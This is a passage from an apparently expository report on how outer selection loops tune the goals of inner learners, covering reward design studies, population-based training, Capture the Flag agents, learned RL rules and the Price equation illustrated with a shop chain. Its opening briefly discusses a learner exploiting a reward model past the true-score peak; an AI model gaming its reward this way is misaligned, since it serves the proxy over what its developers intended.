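An outer loop can help here even if it measures the true score only occasionally, since a few measurements are enough to show roughly where the peak is and when to stop. It can also replace the inner goal before the learner has exploited it too far. Gao and colleagues calculate that if engineers collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model k times along the way, and α and β stay the same each time, the final true score rises by βd log k. The result depends on α and β staying the same, which they did not test.

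### Why the outer criterion can be a poor inner goal

A learner with a short planning horizon or a limited model can do better with an inner goal that differs from the outer criterion. Goodhart's law seems to imply that the two should be as similar as possible, which is right for a learner without limits.

The bonus scheme shows why. It pays the manager according to S − φC, and φ = 1 looks like the only sensible choice. But suppose a fifth of the costs come in so late that the manager never connects them with the discounts that caused them. The manager then in effect maximises S − 0.8φC and stops deepening the discounts when

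S′ = 0.8φC′.

Profit still peaks at S′ = C′, so the best bonus scheme has φ = 1.25. It overstates every cost by a quarter, which cancels the effect of the costs the manager overlooks. The accurate scheme would lead to discounts that are too deep.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general problem, which they developed partly to explain why animals explore and play when no food is at stake. They start with a learner A, a collection of environments, and a fitness function F that scores a whole life. The *optimal reward problem* is to find

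r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where r is a reward function and h is the history of A's life as it learns from r in an environment drawn at random from the collection. In the two-level formula, r takes the place of φ. Nothing requires r* to resemble F.

F scores the whole history h, so mistakes made while learning count against the learner. The best reward function also depends on the learner, A. Two learners in the same environments with the same fitness function may need different rewards, because they make different mistakes. If the search includes a reward function that reproduces the outer criterion, the best reward function in the search will do at least as well as that one.

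### A bird that eats more when it cares less about food

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested how much better a different reward can be. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows into dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the far end of one of them. The bird can move in four directions or eat. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The outer criterion is the average number of worms eaten per step.

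This bird can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it knows only where it is, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm in its own square. It doesn't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal. It learns by counting how often each action in each situation led to each result, and it treats what it sees now as all there is to know.

Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a reward with two parts:

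reward = β_E × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part pays for novelty. It is zero for an action the bird took one step ago and approaches 1 for one it has not taken for a long time. An outer search tried many pairs of weights, simulated a bird with each pair and kept the pair that led to the most worms. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty.

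Sorg and colleagues then ran four kinds of bird for 200,000 steps, 200 times each:

| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| No limit on memory or planning | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird whose inner goal was identical to the outer criterion did about 700 times worse than one acting at random, probably because it gets stuck after its first meal or two. It has recorded finding a worm when it stepped into the end of one corridor, so it goes back there, but the worm is now in another corridor and will stay there until the bird eats it. Each failed visit lowers the bird's estimate of finding food at the old place, but never to zero, and the bird knows of nowhere better, so it can keep stepping in and out of the same square for the rest of its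 life.

The novelty reward breaks this loop. A square the bird has just visited gives almost no reward, so the bird moves on and ends up touring all three corridors. This partly makes up for its lack of memory, but the bird with the best reward still ate about a third fewer worms than the unlimited bird, which remembers the corridors it has checked and can skip them.

The novelty reward also never wears off, because c starts growing again as soon as the bird leaves. Many reinforcement learning methods shrink the exploration bonus as the learner gains experience. That would not work here, because the worm keeps moving and the bird can never remember where it has looked.

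### Why the advantage disappears without limits

If a learner can always find and carry out the behaviour that scores highest on its inner reward, no reward works better than the outer criterion itself. A different reward helps only if the learner falls short when it aims at the criterion directly.

Sorg and colleagues checked this with a bird that could always see the worm but could only plan a fixed number of steps ahead. They searched for the best reward separately for each planning depth. At depth 0 the bird ignored consequences and acted at random, so the reward made no difference. At depths of 8 or more it could plan a route to the worm from any square, and the plain eating reward was already the best. At depths in between, the bird was often too far from the worm to plan a route to it, and the novelty reward kept it moving until it came within range. At some depths this helped as much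 as two more steps of planning.

In another test, the bird had an inaccurate model of the world. A dark room covered two squares in the middle of the grid, and the bird could not tell them apart. With a reward for eating only, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward had a large negative weight, −0.963, on being in places where the model had recently made wrong predictions. With this reward, the bird took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, almost as many as the best possible bird that avoids the room (0.0903).

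The same reward also worked when Sorg and colleagues replaced the dark room with a giant fan that blew the bird backwards. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step with this reward, compared with 0.0335 with the eating reward and 0.0806 with a reward tuned to the fan. So the outer search had found a reward that works in more than one grid, though the two worlds are very alike. Sorg and colleagues had also chosen the ingredients of each reward with the bird's weakness in mind, so the search only had to set two or three weights, which is much easier than finding a useful ingredient that nobody has thought of.

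A reward that suits a limited learner can be wrong for a better one. If an unlimited planner were given a reward with weights of 0.989 for novelty and 0.147 for eating, it would plan the most novel tour of the grid and eat fewer worms than it could. An outer loop that tunes the inner goal therefore has to keep tuning it as the learner improves.

### Population-based training

Simulating a complete life for every candidate reward is easy with a bird on nine squares. It is much harder with a large network that takes weeks to train. *Population-based training*, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, runs the outer loop during training, so the whole process takes no longer than training one network, provided that there are enough computers to train all the networks at once. It works as follows:

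1. Start a population of networks, each with its own random weights and its own randomly chosen settings, such as step size.
2. Train every network by gradient descent on its inner goal.
3. From time to time, score each network on the measure that really counts. Gradient descent never uses this score, so it can be anything a computer can calculate, including the result of a match.
4. When a network has trained for long enough since its last change, compare it with others. If it is doing badly, overwrite its weights and settings with those of a better network.
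5. Change the copied settings slightly at random, and go back to training.

The networks don't need to wait for each other or be directed by a central process. Copying the weights as well as the settings gives the method very high heredity. To match it, an owner would have to clone the best managers, including everything they had learned, and give each clone a slightly different bonus scheme. Copying the weights also lets the method test each new setting on a partly trained network instead of an untrained one.

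A toy problem in the same paper shows how this can correct biased inner goals. The true score is 1.2 − x² − y², which is highest when x and y are both zero. Two learners start at x = y = 0.9, where the score is −0.42. Neither can follow the true score directly. One learner's inner goal ignores y, and the other's ignores x. If they train separately, each brings one variable to zero, leaves the other at 0.9 and gets stuck at a score of 0.39.

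Suppose one learner copies the other's weights, and a random change to its settings then makes its inner goal depend partly on the number it had left out. It starts with one number already near zero and can reduce the other, so the score can rise towards 1.2. The outer loop doesn't have to find one correct goal for the whole of training, because two goals that each fail alone can succeed when used one after the other. But since it selects networks by their current scores, it favours settings that raise the score quickly.

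### Capture the Flag

The Capture the Flag agents combine a tuned inner goal with population-based training. Two teams try to carry each other's flags back to their own bases, and a player can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. Each agent sees only the pixels on its screen and the points it receives. A match lasts five minutes, or 4,500 actions per agent, and the team with more captures wins.

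Thirteen kinds of event can produce points, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or having one's own flag captured. An agent's function w is simply a list of thirteen numbers, one reward for each kind of event. If ρₜ is the event at step t and π is the agent's way of playing, the two objectives are

inner: choose π to maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)],

outer: choose w and the learning settings to maximise P(the agent's team wins),

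where the agent in the outer objective is the one that the inner objective produces. The discount γ is 0.99, so each step of delay makes a reward count for 1% less.

With that discount, the agents give very little weight to distant rewards. At the start of a match, a reward for winning five minutes later counts for 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, of its full value. Even 30 seconds before the end, it counts for only about 1%. Jaderberg and colleagues trained one agent only on +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned nothing.

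Teammates and opponents all came from the population of 30 agents, usually with similar skill, so that the result of each match was uncertain and therefore informative. Every so often, the program used past matches to estimate how likely a team of one agent was to beat a team of another. If the estimate crossed the paper's 70% threshold, the losing agent copied the winner's network, rewards and settings. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. The agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

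Training took about 450,000 games, so an agent could go through at most 450 such changes, and any one reward would change about 22 times. The researchers had decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, and raising or lowering a reward by 20% never changes its sign. Selection could therefore adjust how much a tag was worth compared with a capture, but it could not penalise a harmful event that the researchers had marked as good.

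Early in training, the agents' rewards put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. Agents also defended their home base more often towards the end. This makes sense because a beginner that never touches the flag needs to learn that first, whereas a good player gains more from stopping the other side.

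For comparison, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents with the game's standard points: 6 for capturing a flag, 5 if a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying a flag, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging any other opponent. There is no penalty when the other team scores. The best of these agents levelled off below strong human players, while the full agents went well beyond them.

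The full agents also had a better memory and a network that ran at two speeds, so this comparison does not isolate the rewards. A side test does so more clearly. In it, two copies of an agent collected flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents:

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Standard points, playing against itself | 9 |
| Standard points, population-based training | 14 |
| Tuned rewards, population-based training | 23 |
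| Tuned rewards and two-speed network | 37 |

Replacing the standard points with tuned rewards, with everything else the same, raised the average from 14 to 23 flags. The new network design added even more. But the side test leaves out tagging and defence, so these gains may not fully carry over to real matches.

Forty people with experience of such games then played against and alongside the agents on maps that none of them had seen. A team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. After 12 hours of practice, two professional games testers who could talk to each other won only 25% of games against a pair of agents and drew 6.3%. But when they played on one complicated map that stayed the same, they could win consistently after studying the agents' usual routes for six hours.

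The agents also reacted faster than people, in about 258 milliseconds compared with 559, and tagged more accurately, hitting 80% of the time compared with 48%. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often than before but still more often than people did.

### Learning rules found by an outer loop

In Capture the Flag, people wrote the learning algorithm and the outer loop only adjusted its rewards and settings. An outer loop can also produce the algorithm itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes an early method for learning both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes a much larger successor called DiscoRL.

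In DiscoRL, a second network, the *meta-network*, takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and supplies the loss function that the agent is trained to reduce. The meta-network starts out random, so the first agents learn almost nothing useful. Hundreds of agents train in parallel in different environments, all using the same meta-network. The outer loop then uses gradients to estimate how a small change in the meta-network would affect their performance, and changes it accordingly. It doesn't select or copy agents.

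Oh and colleagues trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They used it without further changes to train agents on two collections of unfamiliar games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They trained a second version, Disco103, on all 103 of these environments. They tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban as well. The rule matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and it improved as they added more varied environments to its training.

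DiscoRL changes how the agent uses the environment's reward but leaves the reward itself unchanged. It also gives agents extra predictions with no assigned meaning. Without anyone designing them to be forecasts, the meta-network turned some of these into forecasts of events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards. These are useful to a learner that looks only a short way ahead.

### A trained model that proposes rewards

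The outer loops in the foraging and Capture the Flag experiments find better rewards by random variation, and the part that generates new candidates never improves. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DERL, which uses a small language model with half a billion weights to propose reward functions and trains it on how well its proposals work.

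The proposer combines four simple checks into a formula. For tasks with many steps, the checks are whether the learner succeeded, g₁, and how good its steps were in the first, middle and last third of the attempt, g₂, g₃ and g₄. One possible formula is

g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3.

In each outer round, the proposer writes several formulas, and a separate copy of the inner learner trains on each. The outer criterion is each copy's success rate on a held-out fifth of the training tasks. The proposer then learns by GRPO to write more formulas like those that produced the best learners. Finally, a new inner learner trains on all the training tasks with the chosen formula and is scored on separate test tasks.

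A second version, DERL-full, keeps the best inner learner after each round and continues training it with new formulas, much as population-based training does. It therefore finds a sequence of rewards instead of a single one, and the new learner trains on them in the same order during the final training.

Cheng and colleagues tested both versions on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), simulated school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and mathematics problems (MATH). The table gives success rates in percent. "New kinds" are types of task missing from training. The hand-designed reward is RLVMR, a published method.

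| Reward | Household, familiar kinds | Household, new kinds | Science, familiar kinds | Science, new kinds | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Plain average of the four checks | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 | 54.9 |
| Hand-designed reward | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 | – |
| DERL, one formula | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 | 60.5 |
| DERL-full | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 | 60.9 |

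The outer loop selects for success, but success was a poor goal for the inner learner on long tasks. On familiar household tasks, though, the plain average improved results 80% as much as DERL's single formula, without any search. The outer loop mattered far more on new kinds of household task, where the plain average gained less than one point and DERL's formula gained 35. DERL-full scored 98.2% on familiar science tasks, but little of that performance carried over to new ones.

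The final learners trained for no longer than the learners they were compared with, but this comparison excludes the computing used to search for a reward formula. For household tasks, the search took 16 outer rounds to produce a single formula, and each formula tried along the way needed its own training run. When the search methods had equal computing budgets, the trained proposer found better rewards than random search or a language model that did not learn from its trials.

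In mathematics, taking a plain average of correctness and three seemingly harmless checks lowered accuracy by about four points compared with rewarding correctness alone. The checks tested whether the answer was in the required format, whether the solution contained markers such as "Step 1", and whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the text. DERL avoided that loss but beat the correctness reward by less than two points. The outer criterion was already a fairly good inner goal because a mathematics problem requires only one answer, rather than a long series of actions in a simulated world.

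## When selection outweighs the inner learner's bias

Suppose the owner never finds a better bonus scheme, and every manager keeps drifting towards whatever raises this week's sales. Closing and copying shops once a year can still keep the chain profitable, but only if it moves the chain towards good habits faster than the managers move away from them. The Price equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970 and extended in 1972, expresses both movements in the same units.

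### The Price equation

Let z be a trait that the owner could measure in every shop. Here z is *quality focus*, the share of a manager's effort that goes into bringing customers back, through fresh stock and short queues, rather than into this week's sales. Let w, which biologists call fitness, be the number of shops next year that descend from a given shop this year, counting the shop itself if it stays open. Let Δz be the change from a shop's focus this year to the average focus of its successors next year.

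Write E for an average over this year's shops, and z̄ and w̄ for the averages of z and w. A shop with two successors counts twice in next year's average, so that average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Multiplying by w̄ and subtracting w̄z̄ gives the change in the average, Δz̄:

w̄Δz̄ = E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz).

The first two terms on the right are the definition of the covariance of w and z, so

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

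The covariance is the outer loop's correction. It is positive if shops with more quality focus leave more successors. The second term is change inside the shops that reaches their successors, including drift caused by a biased inner goal. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that this term covers every influence apart from selection, even a stroke of lightning. A shortage of good staff that makes all the shops sloppier would therefore look the same in this term as a bad bonus scheme.

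The second term also weights each shop's change by w. If a manager ruins a shop so badly that it closes without successors, that shop adds nothing to the drift, however far it had slipped.

### A chain with two kinds of shop

Half of the shops have a quality focus of 0.8, and each leaves 1.2 successors on average. The other half have a focus of 0.4 and leave 0.8. The average focus is 0.6, the average of w is 1, and

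Cov(w, z) = ½(1.2 × 0.8) + ½(0.8 × 0.4) − 0.6 = 0.04.

Selection therefore adds 0.04 to the average in one round. If a year of chasing weekly sales lowers every shop's focus by 0.03, the net change is +0.01 and the chain improves slightly. If that loss doubles to 0.06, the net change is −0.02 and the chain gets worse, even though the owner is still copying the right shops.

Now suppose the successors keep only half of a shop's difference from the average, perhaps because the staff who made the shop unusual have left. Successors of the 0.8 shops then have a focus of 0.7, and successors of the 0.4 shops have 0.5. Next year's average before any drift is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, so selection adds only 0.02, too little to offset even the smaller drift. Frank gives a second version of the equation that includes this effect directly, by multiplying the covariance by the slope of successors'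 traits on their predecessors' traits. That slope measures heredity and is one half here.

Shops that stay open may keep their character better than new ones. In a chain of 100, the owner could close 10 of the 0.4 shops and open 10 copies of the 0.8 shops. If only the new shops lose half their difference from the chain's average, selection adds 0.03, which exactly cancels the smaller drift. Closing a bad shop requires no copying, so poor heredity doesn't weaken that part of selection.

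### What selection needs

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* names three requirements for evolution: replication, variation and selection. The Price equation helps to show how much of each is enough, which also depends on how fast the learners drift and how many there are.

If every manager had a focus of 0.6, the covariance would be zero, and the owner could close half of the chain without changing the average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the covariance as a product,

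Cov(w, z) = β × Var(z),

where β is the slope of the straight line that best fits w to z. In this chain β is 1 and the variance is 0.04. At that slope, selection matches a drift of 0.03 only while the variance is at least 0.03, which means a standard deviation of about 0.17. It also has to be variation in the right trait. A chain can have very different shopfronts and the same bonus scheme everywhere.

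Without heredity, the owner gains nothing from identifying the best shops every year, because the successors average 0.6 whichever shops they come from. For selection to match a drift of 0.03 in this example, successors have to keep three quarters of the original shop's difference from the average.

The slope β is the link between the trait and survival. If profit depended only on the street a shop stood in, and careful managers were no more likely to have a good street, β would be zero. The slope also shrinks when something other than performance decides how many successors each shop has. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, gives the example of groups whose output depends on limited space. They all produce about the same number of descendants, so there is little selection between them. There is also little selection between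 shops in a chain that has to keep exactly one in each town, each run according to local practice. If running down the stock makes this year's accounts look better, β can be negative, and the outer loop then spreads the managers' mistake instead of correcting it.

Drift also has to be slow compared with the rounds of selection. The 0.03 is the total of a year's weekly changes. If the owner closed and copied shops at the same rates but only every second year, drift would total 0.06 per round and outweigh selection (though a shorter horizon also has drawbacks). Frank describes a model with the same effect, in which microbes live in colonies that start from genetically identical founders and eventually die out. Microbes that put more energy into grabbing food outgrow their neighbours, but a colony full of them uses its food badly and sends out fewer migrants. Without mutation, nothing can evolve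 within a colony, and selection between colonies sets the level of grabbing. With mutation, strains that grab more spread inside each colony while it is sending out migrants, so the level of grabbing rises across the whole population. A tenfold higher mutation rate raises it further.

The last requirement is a population large enough for selection to outweigh chance. Suppose luck gives each shop's number of successors a standard deviation of 1. With N shops, luck then moves the average focus by about 0.2/√N in a typical round. In a chain of 25 shops, that is 0.04, as much as selection adds. The chain needs 400 shops for luck's effect to be no larger than the net gain of 0.01. Gardner removes chance from the equation by defining w as the expected number of successors. This helps define selection, but an owner has only the actual successors to work with.

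Luck can also eliminate the better kind of shop. Suppose shops close at random, one at a time, and the owner replaces each with a copy of an existing shop, choosing any given careful shop 1.5 times as often as any given careless one. If a chain of N shops starts with equal numbers of each kind and there is no drift, the careful kind eventually takes over with probability 1/(1 + 1.5^(−N/2)). That is 69% in a chain of 4, 88% in a chain of 10 and over 99.9% in a chain of 40. With an advantage of 1.05 instead of 1.5, the probability is only 73% even in a chain of 40.

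### Selection uses up variation

A net gain of 0.01 in the first round doesn't mean 0.10 after ten. Suppose copying is exact, the two kinds of shop keep their rates of 1.2 and 0.8, and every shop drifts down by 0.03 a year. The ratio of careful to careless shops then grows by half each round:

| Round | Careful shops at the start | Selection adds | Drift removes | Average focus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
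| 1 | 50% | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.610 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.619 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.614 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.603 |
| 6 | 88% | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.588 |

The chain improves for three years, then declines, and after six years is worse than when it started. By then 92% of the shops are of the originally careful kind, so selection has little variation left to act on. Meanwhile, the focus of these shops has fallen from 0.8 to 0.62.

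This is the worst kind of drift for selection, because all shops slip by the same amount, which creates no differences between them. Suppose instead that each year 7.5% of the careful managers turn into complete sales-chasers, dropping from 0.8 to 0.4, while the rest don't change. In a chain of only careful shops, this also lowers the average by 0.03 in the first year. But now the shops that have slipped stand out, and the owner can close them.

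In his 2011 paper, Frank sets out the classic result for this situation, which comes from the genetics of harmful mutations. If a fraction μ of the good type turns bad each round, and the bad type leaves a fraction s fewer successors, the share of the bad type settles at

q = μ/s.

Careless shops leave a third fewer successors than careful ones, so s is 1/3 and q is 0.075 × 3 = 22.5%. The average focus rises from 0.6 to 0.71 and stays there. When half of the shops are careless, selection removes them about twice as fast as careful managers become careless. As careless shops become rarer, selection removes fewer each year, until the two rates are equal.

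So an outer loop that works as intended can still leave nearly a quarter of the shops chasing sales. It holds the error at a constant level but doesn't eliminate it. Reducing the error further requires harsher selection or fewer managers who turn to chasing sales. Selection can favour bonus schemes under which fewer managers turn if shops have different schemes and new shops copy them.

Frank also describes the biologist Leigh Van Valen's work on whole groups of species, which uses the same formula. Sexual species sometimes give rise to asexual ones, which grow faster at first. But in Van Valen's model, asexual lineages die out more often and form new species less often than sexual ones. If μ is the rate at which the asexual type increases within groups and s is its disadvantage between groups, the fraction of species that are asexual will be about μ/s.

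### Inherited and discarded learning

In the examples so far, a shop's successors inherit its drift. The owner could instead keep a written manual for each shop, restart the shop from it every January and give new shops a copy. Managers would still drift during the year, but their drift would not carry over to the next. If z now stands for the focus written in the manual, the drift no longer enters the second term. Selection adds 0.04 in the first round with nothing offsetting it, even if every manager drifts by 0.06 before December.

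Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats both arrangements with the same equation. Let θ be a learner's starting point and D the total change it makes during a round. If the outer loop discards that change, fitness depends on where the learner finishes but only the starting point is passed on. With w̄ set to 1 and exact copying, the average starting point changes by

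Cov(w(θ + D), θ).

If successors inherit what the learner acquired, D appears a second time:

Cov(w(θ + D), θ) + E(wD).

D is the sum of all the inner updates in the round. If K updates all push in the same direction, the inherited drift grows with K, while selection still acts only once.

An outer loop that discards learning, Frank notes, finds starting points from which learners learn well. Hinton and Nowlan's animals, for example, pass on only their starting points. If successors inherit learning, as they inherit learned weights in population-based training, the outer loop instead finds better answers to the problem at hand. Which arrangement works better depends on the task, as it did for the simulated cheetahs.

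Frank's examples of inherited learning include the look-ahead optimiser, a training method that runs several ordinary steps, moves a stored copy of the weights part of the way towards the result, and starts again from there. But its fast and slow updates both reduce the same loss, so the slow updates cannot correct a bias in that loss. Frank also uses "bias" more broadly than this report does, to cover anything that changes a learner's parameters other than random noise and the direct pull of performance. This includes momentum, a standard technique that often speeds up training.

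Discarding each year's learning stops the drift from building up, but each shop still slips during the year. Selection can partly compensate. If a December focus of 0.8 is best for profit and every manager slips by 0.03, selection will favour manuals that start at 0.83. This works only if managers stop short of the sales peak. If they always reach it by December, the manual makes no difference, and the owner has to select on the bonus scheme instead.

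Discarding managers' changes also wastes what they have learned about their customers. Inheriting the changes is better only when what managers learn adds more to profit than their bias takes away.

Many cases lie in between. Frank's 2011 paper discusses Bruce Levin and James Bull's idea of short-sighted evolution in parasites, which they applied to HIV. During a long infection, strains that compete harder for the host's resources spread and do more damage. If these strains rarely reach another host, their gains end with the host, as a tumour's do, and the parasites that start new infections stay fairly mild. If they often reach new hosts, virulence builds up in the whole parasite population. The outcome depends on how much of the inner change is passed on. If shops slip by 0.06 a year and a fraction f of this reaches their successors, selection outweighs the slippage in the first round when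 0.06f is less than 0.04, that is, when f is below two thirds.

### How much can survive copying

Copying errors also limit how complicated an inherited method can be. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated this limit, the *error threshold*, for molecules that copy themselves. Suppose a shop's method consists of L practices, and each new copy gets any one of them wrong with probability μ. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − μ)^L. Suppose also that the perfect method leaves σ times as many successors as any method with a mistake in it. If accidental repairs are negligible, the perfect method persists only if

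σ(1 − μ)^L > 1, which means L < ln σ / −ln(1 − μ) ≈ ln σ / μ.

With the shops' advantage of σ = 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 and an error rate of 1% per practice, the limit is 40 practices. With 41, errors destroy perfect copies faster than selection multiplies them. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the limit to 405, while raising the advantage from 1.5 to 10 raises it only to 229. More accurate copying helps much more than harsher selection because the limit grows only with the logarithm of σ.

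*Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) applies the formula to the first self-copying molecules. It estimates that, without error correction, they made one error per 100 to 1,000 units copied, which limited their length to roughly 100 to 1,000 units. Frank explains the paradox that Eigen noticed in this limit. A molecule needs error-correcting machinery to become long, but it must already be long to contain the instructions for that machinery.

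Researchers disagree about how generally the threshold applies. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) links it to the observation that mutation rates are inversely proportional to genome length. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) warns against this inference because the formula assumes that one sequence is fitter than the rest, which are all equally fit. The threshold is also less sharp in a finite population. According to *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011), the best type can still die out below the threshold, but the expected time until it does grows by several orders of magnitude.

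The warning matters for the shops because one mistake in the manual rarely removes the whole advantage. Suppose each practice independently raises a shop's number of successors by about 1% and is copied wrongly 0.1% of the time. By the formula μ/s, about 10% of shops will have any given practice wrong, however long the manual is. Hardly any manual will be perfect, but most of their contents will be right. Eigen's limit applies to methods that fail completely if one part is missing.

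If selection on a practice is weaker than the rate at which copying corrupts it, μ/s exceeds 1 and the practice disappears. Branwen argues similarly about traditional cultures. They rarely die out, their survival depends only slightly on any one of their thousands of practices, and those practices change quickly, so what selection there is goes to removing new errors. Branwen gives no measured rates, but the argument fits the essay's observation that traditional farming, where people see the results of each harvest, works much better than traditional medicine.

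That difference suggests another way around the limit. Copying doesn't need to preserve what each generation can relearn from experience. A manual can leave out the price of bread if every manager can work it out from a few weeks of sales. That leaves room for practices whose benefits appear only in the annual accounts.

### Why the equation predicts nothing by itself

The Price equation holds for any set of numbers, so no result could contradict it. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win, you have to score one more goal than the other team. Frank, who had called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995, agrees that it solves no problem that other methods can't. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know that the aim is to score more goals. The equation likewise defines selection and separates it from every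 other cause of change.

The prediction in the six-round table depends on the added assumptions that the copying rates stay at 1.2 and 0.8, that every shop slips by 0.03 and that copying is exact. Having only two kinds of shop also helps. As *A stochastic version of the Price equation reveals the interplay* explains, the average of a population with two types determines the share of each, so the calculation can run from round to round. If quality focus varied continuously, one would also have to assume a distribution, such as the normal, or follow the variance with a second equation, as *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) does.

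Price came to think the equation was less useful than he had hoped. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* describes a 1973 letter in which he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. In the shops, the same 0.04 could come from a slope of 1 and a variance of 0.04, or from a slope of 4 and a variance of 0.01. In the second case the shops are nearly alike but selection is harsh, so adding the same amount of variance would speed up selection four times as much as in the first.

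A more serious objection is that the terms may not mean what they seem to. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the equation is so general that its terms are meaningless unless they are based on a suitable model. Suppose the careful shops are all on rich streets and make more money only for that reason. The covariance is still 0.04, and the average focus still rises by 0.04 before drift. But if the owner opens the copies on poor streets, they will do no better than other shops there, and the correction will fade. *The Generalized Price Equation* therefore derives a different version for each statistical model of how fitness arises. A version that includes both focus and street could give focus a slope of zero, provided some careful shops were on poor streets or some careless ones on rich streets. Frank's 2012 paper splits fitness between several traits in much the same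 way, but treats this as an extension of the Price equation rather than a replacement.

In this chain, every careful shop is on a rich street and every careless one is on a poor street, so the owner cannot tell from the accounts which of the two explanations is right. The owner would have to open a few careful shops on poor streets and see whether they make more money than the careless ones there.

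## How long to wait before judging a learner

The owner can learn from opening careful shops on poor streets only if the shops trade for long enough. Suppose one manager runs clearance sales and makes a steady £60,000 a year. Another trains the staff and makes £40,000 in the first year, with profit rising by £20,000 a year after that. An owner who judges after one year will close the shop with the trained staff. In the second year both shops make the same, and from the third year on the shop with the trained staff makes more. An owner who goes by total profit since opening has to wait for the fourth year's accounts to see that shop ahead, because after three years both have made £180,000.

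A four-year horizon has drawbacks too. In twelve years, the owner gets three selection rounds instead of twelve, a hopeless shop loses money for four years before it closes, and any drift that successors inherit has longer to build up. The benefit is that averaging over four years halves the noise if luck varies independently from year to year.

A larger chain also reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce the preference for quick results, because clearance sales do best in the first year in every town. Judging after a short time therefore introduces its own bias, even if the owner measures exactly the right thing.

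### Judging every million steps

In the shops, short horizons and wrong inner goals are hard to tell apart. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) studied short horizons almost in isolation. They used PPO, a common policy gradient method, to train simulated bodies to walk and run. Apart from a small bonus for varied actions, the agents learned from the same reward that the outer loop used to rank them, so a wrong inner goal cannot explain much of what went wrong.

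Ordinary population-based training used 32 agents. After every million steps, the program scored each agent on its average reward over 512 attempts and replaced the worst eight with copies of the best eight. It then multiplied the copies' settings by 0.8 or 1.25. The settings were the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, and the weight on the bonus for varied actions.

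For comparison, random search ran 32 agents to the end with random settings and no copying. The table shows the best agent's score after 50 million and 1 billion steps, averaged over the middle half of seven runs. "Mixed" is the method Doulazmi and colleagues propose.

| Body | Random search, 50 million | Ordinary, 50 million | Mixed, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Ordinary, 1 billion | Mixed, 1 billion |
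|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, ordinary population-based training was well ahead of random search after 50 million steps. Over the next 950 million steps it gained only 48 points, while random search more than doubled its score. By the end, random search was ahead on four of the five bodies. Population-based training's early lead was less consistent across bodies, and on the humanoid random search was already ahead after 50 million steps.

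### How a population gets stuck

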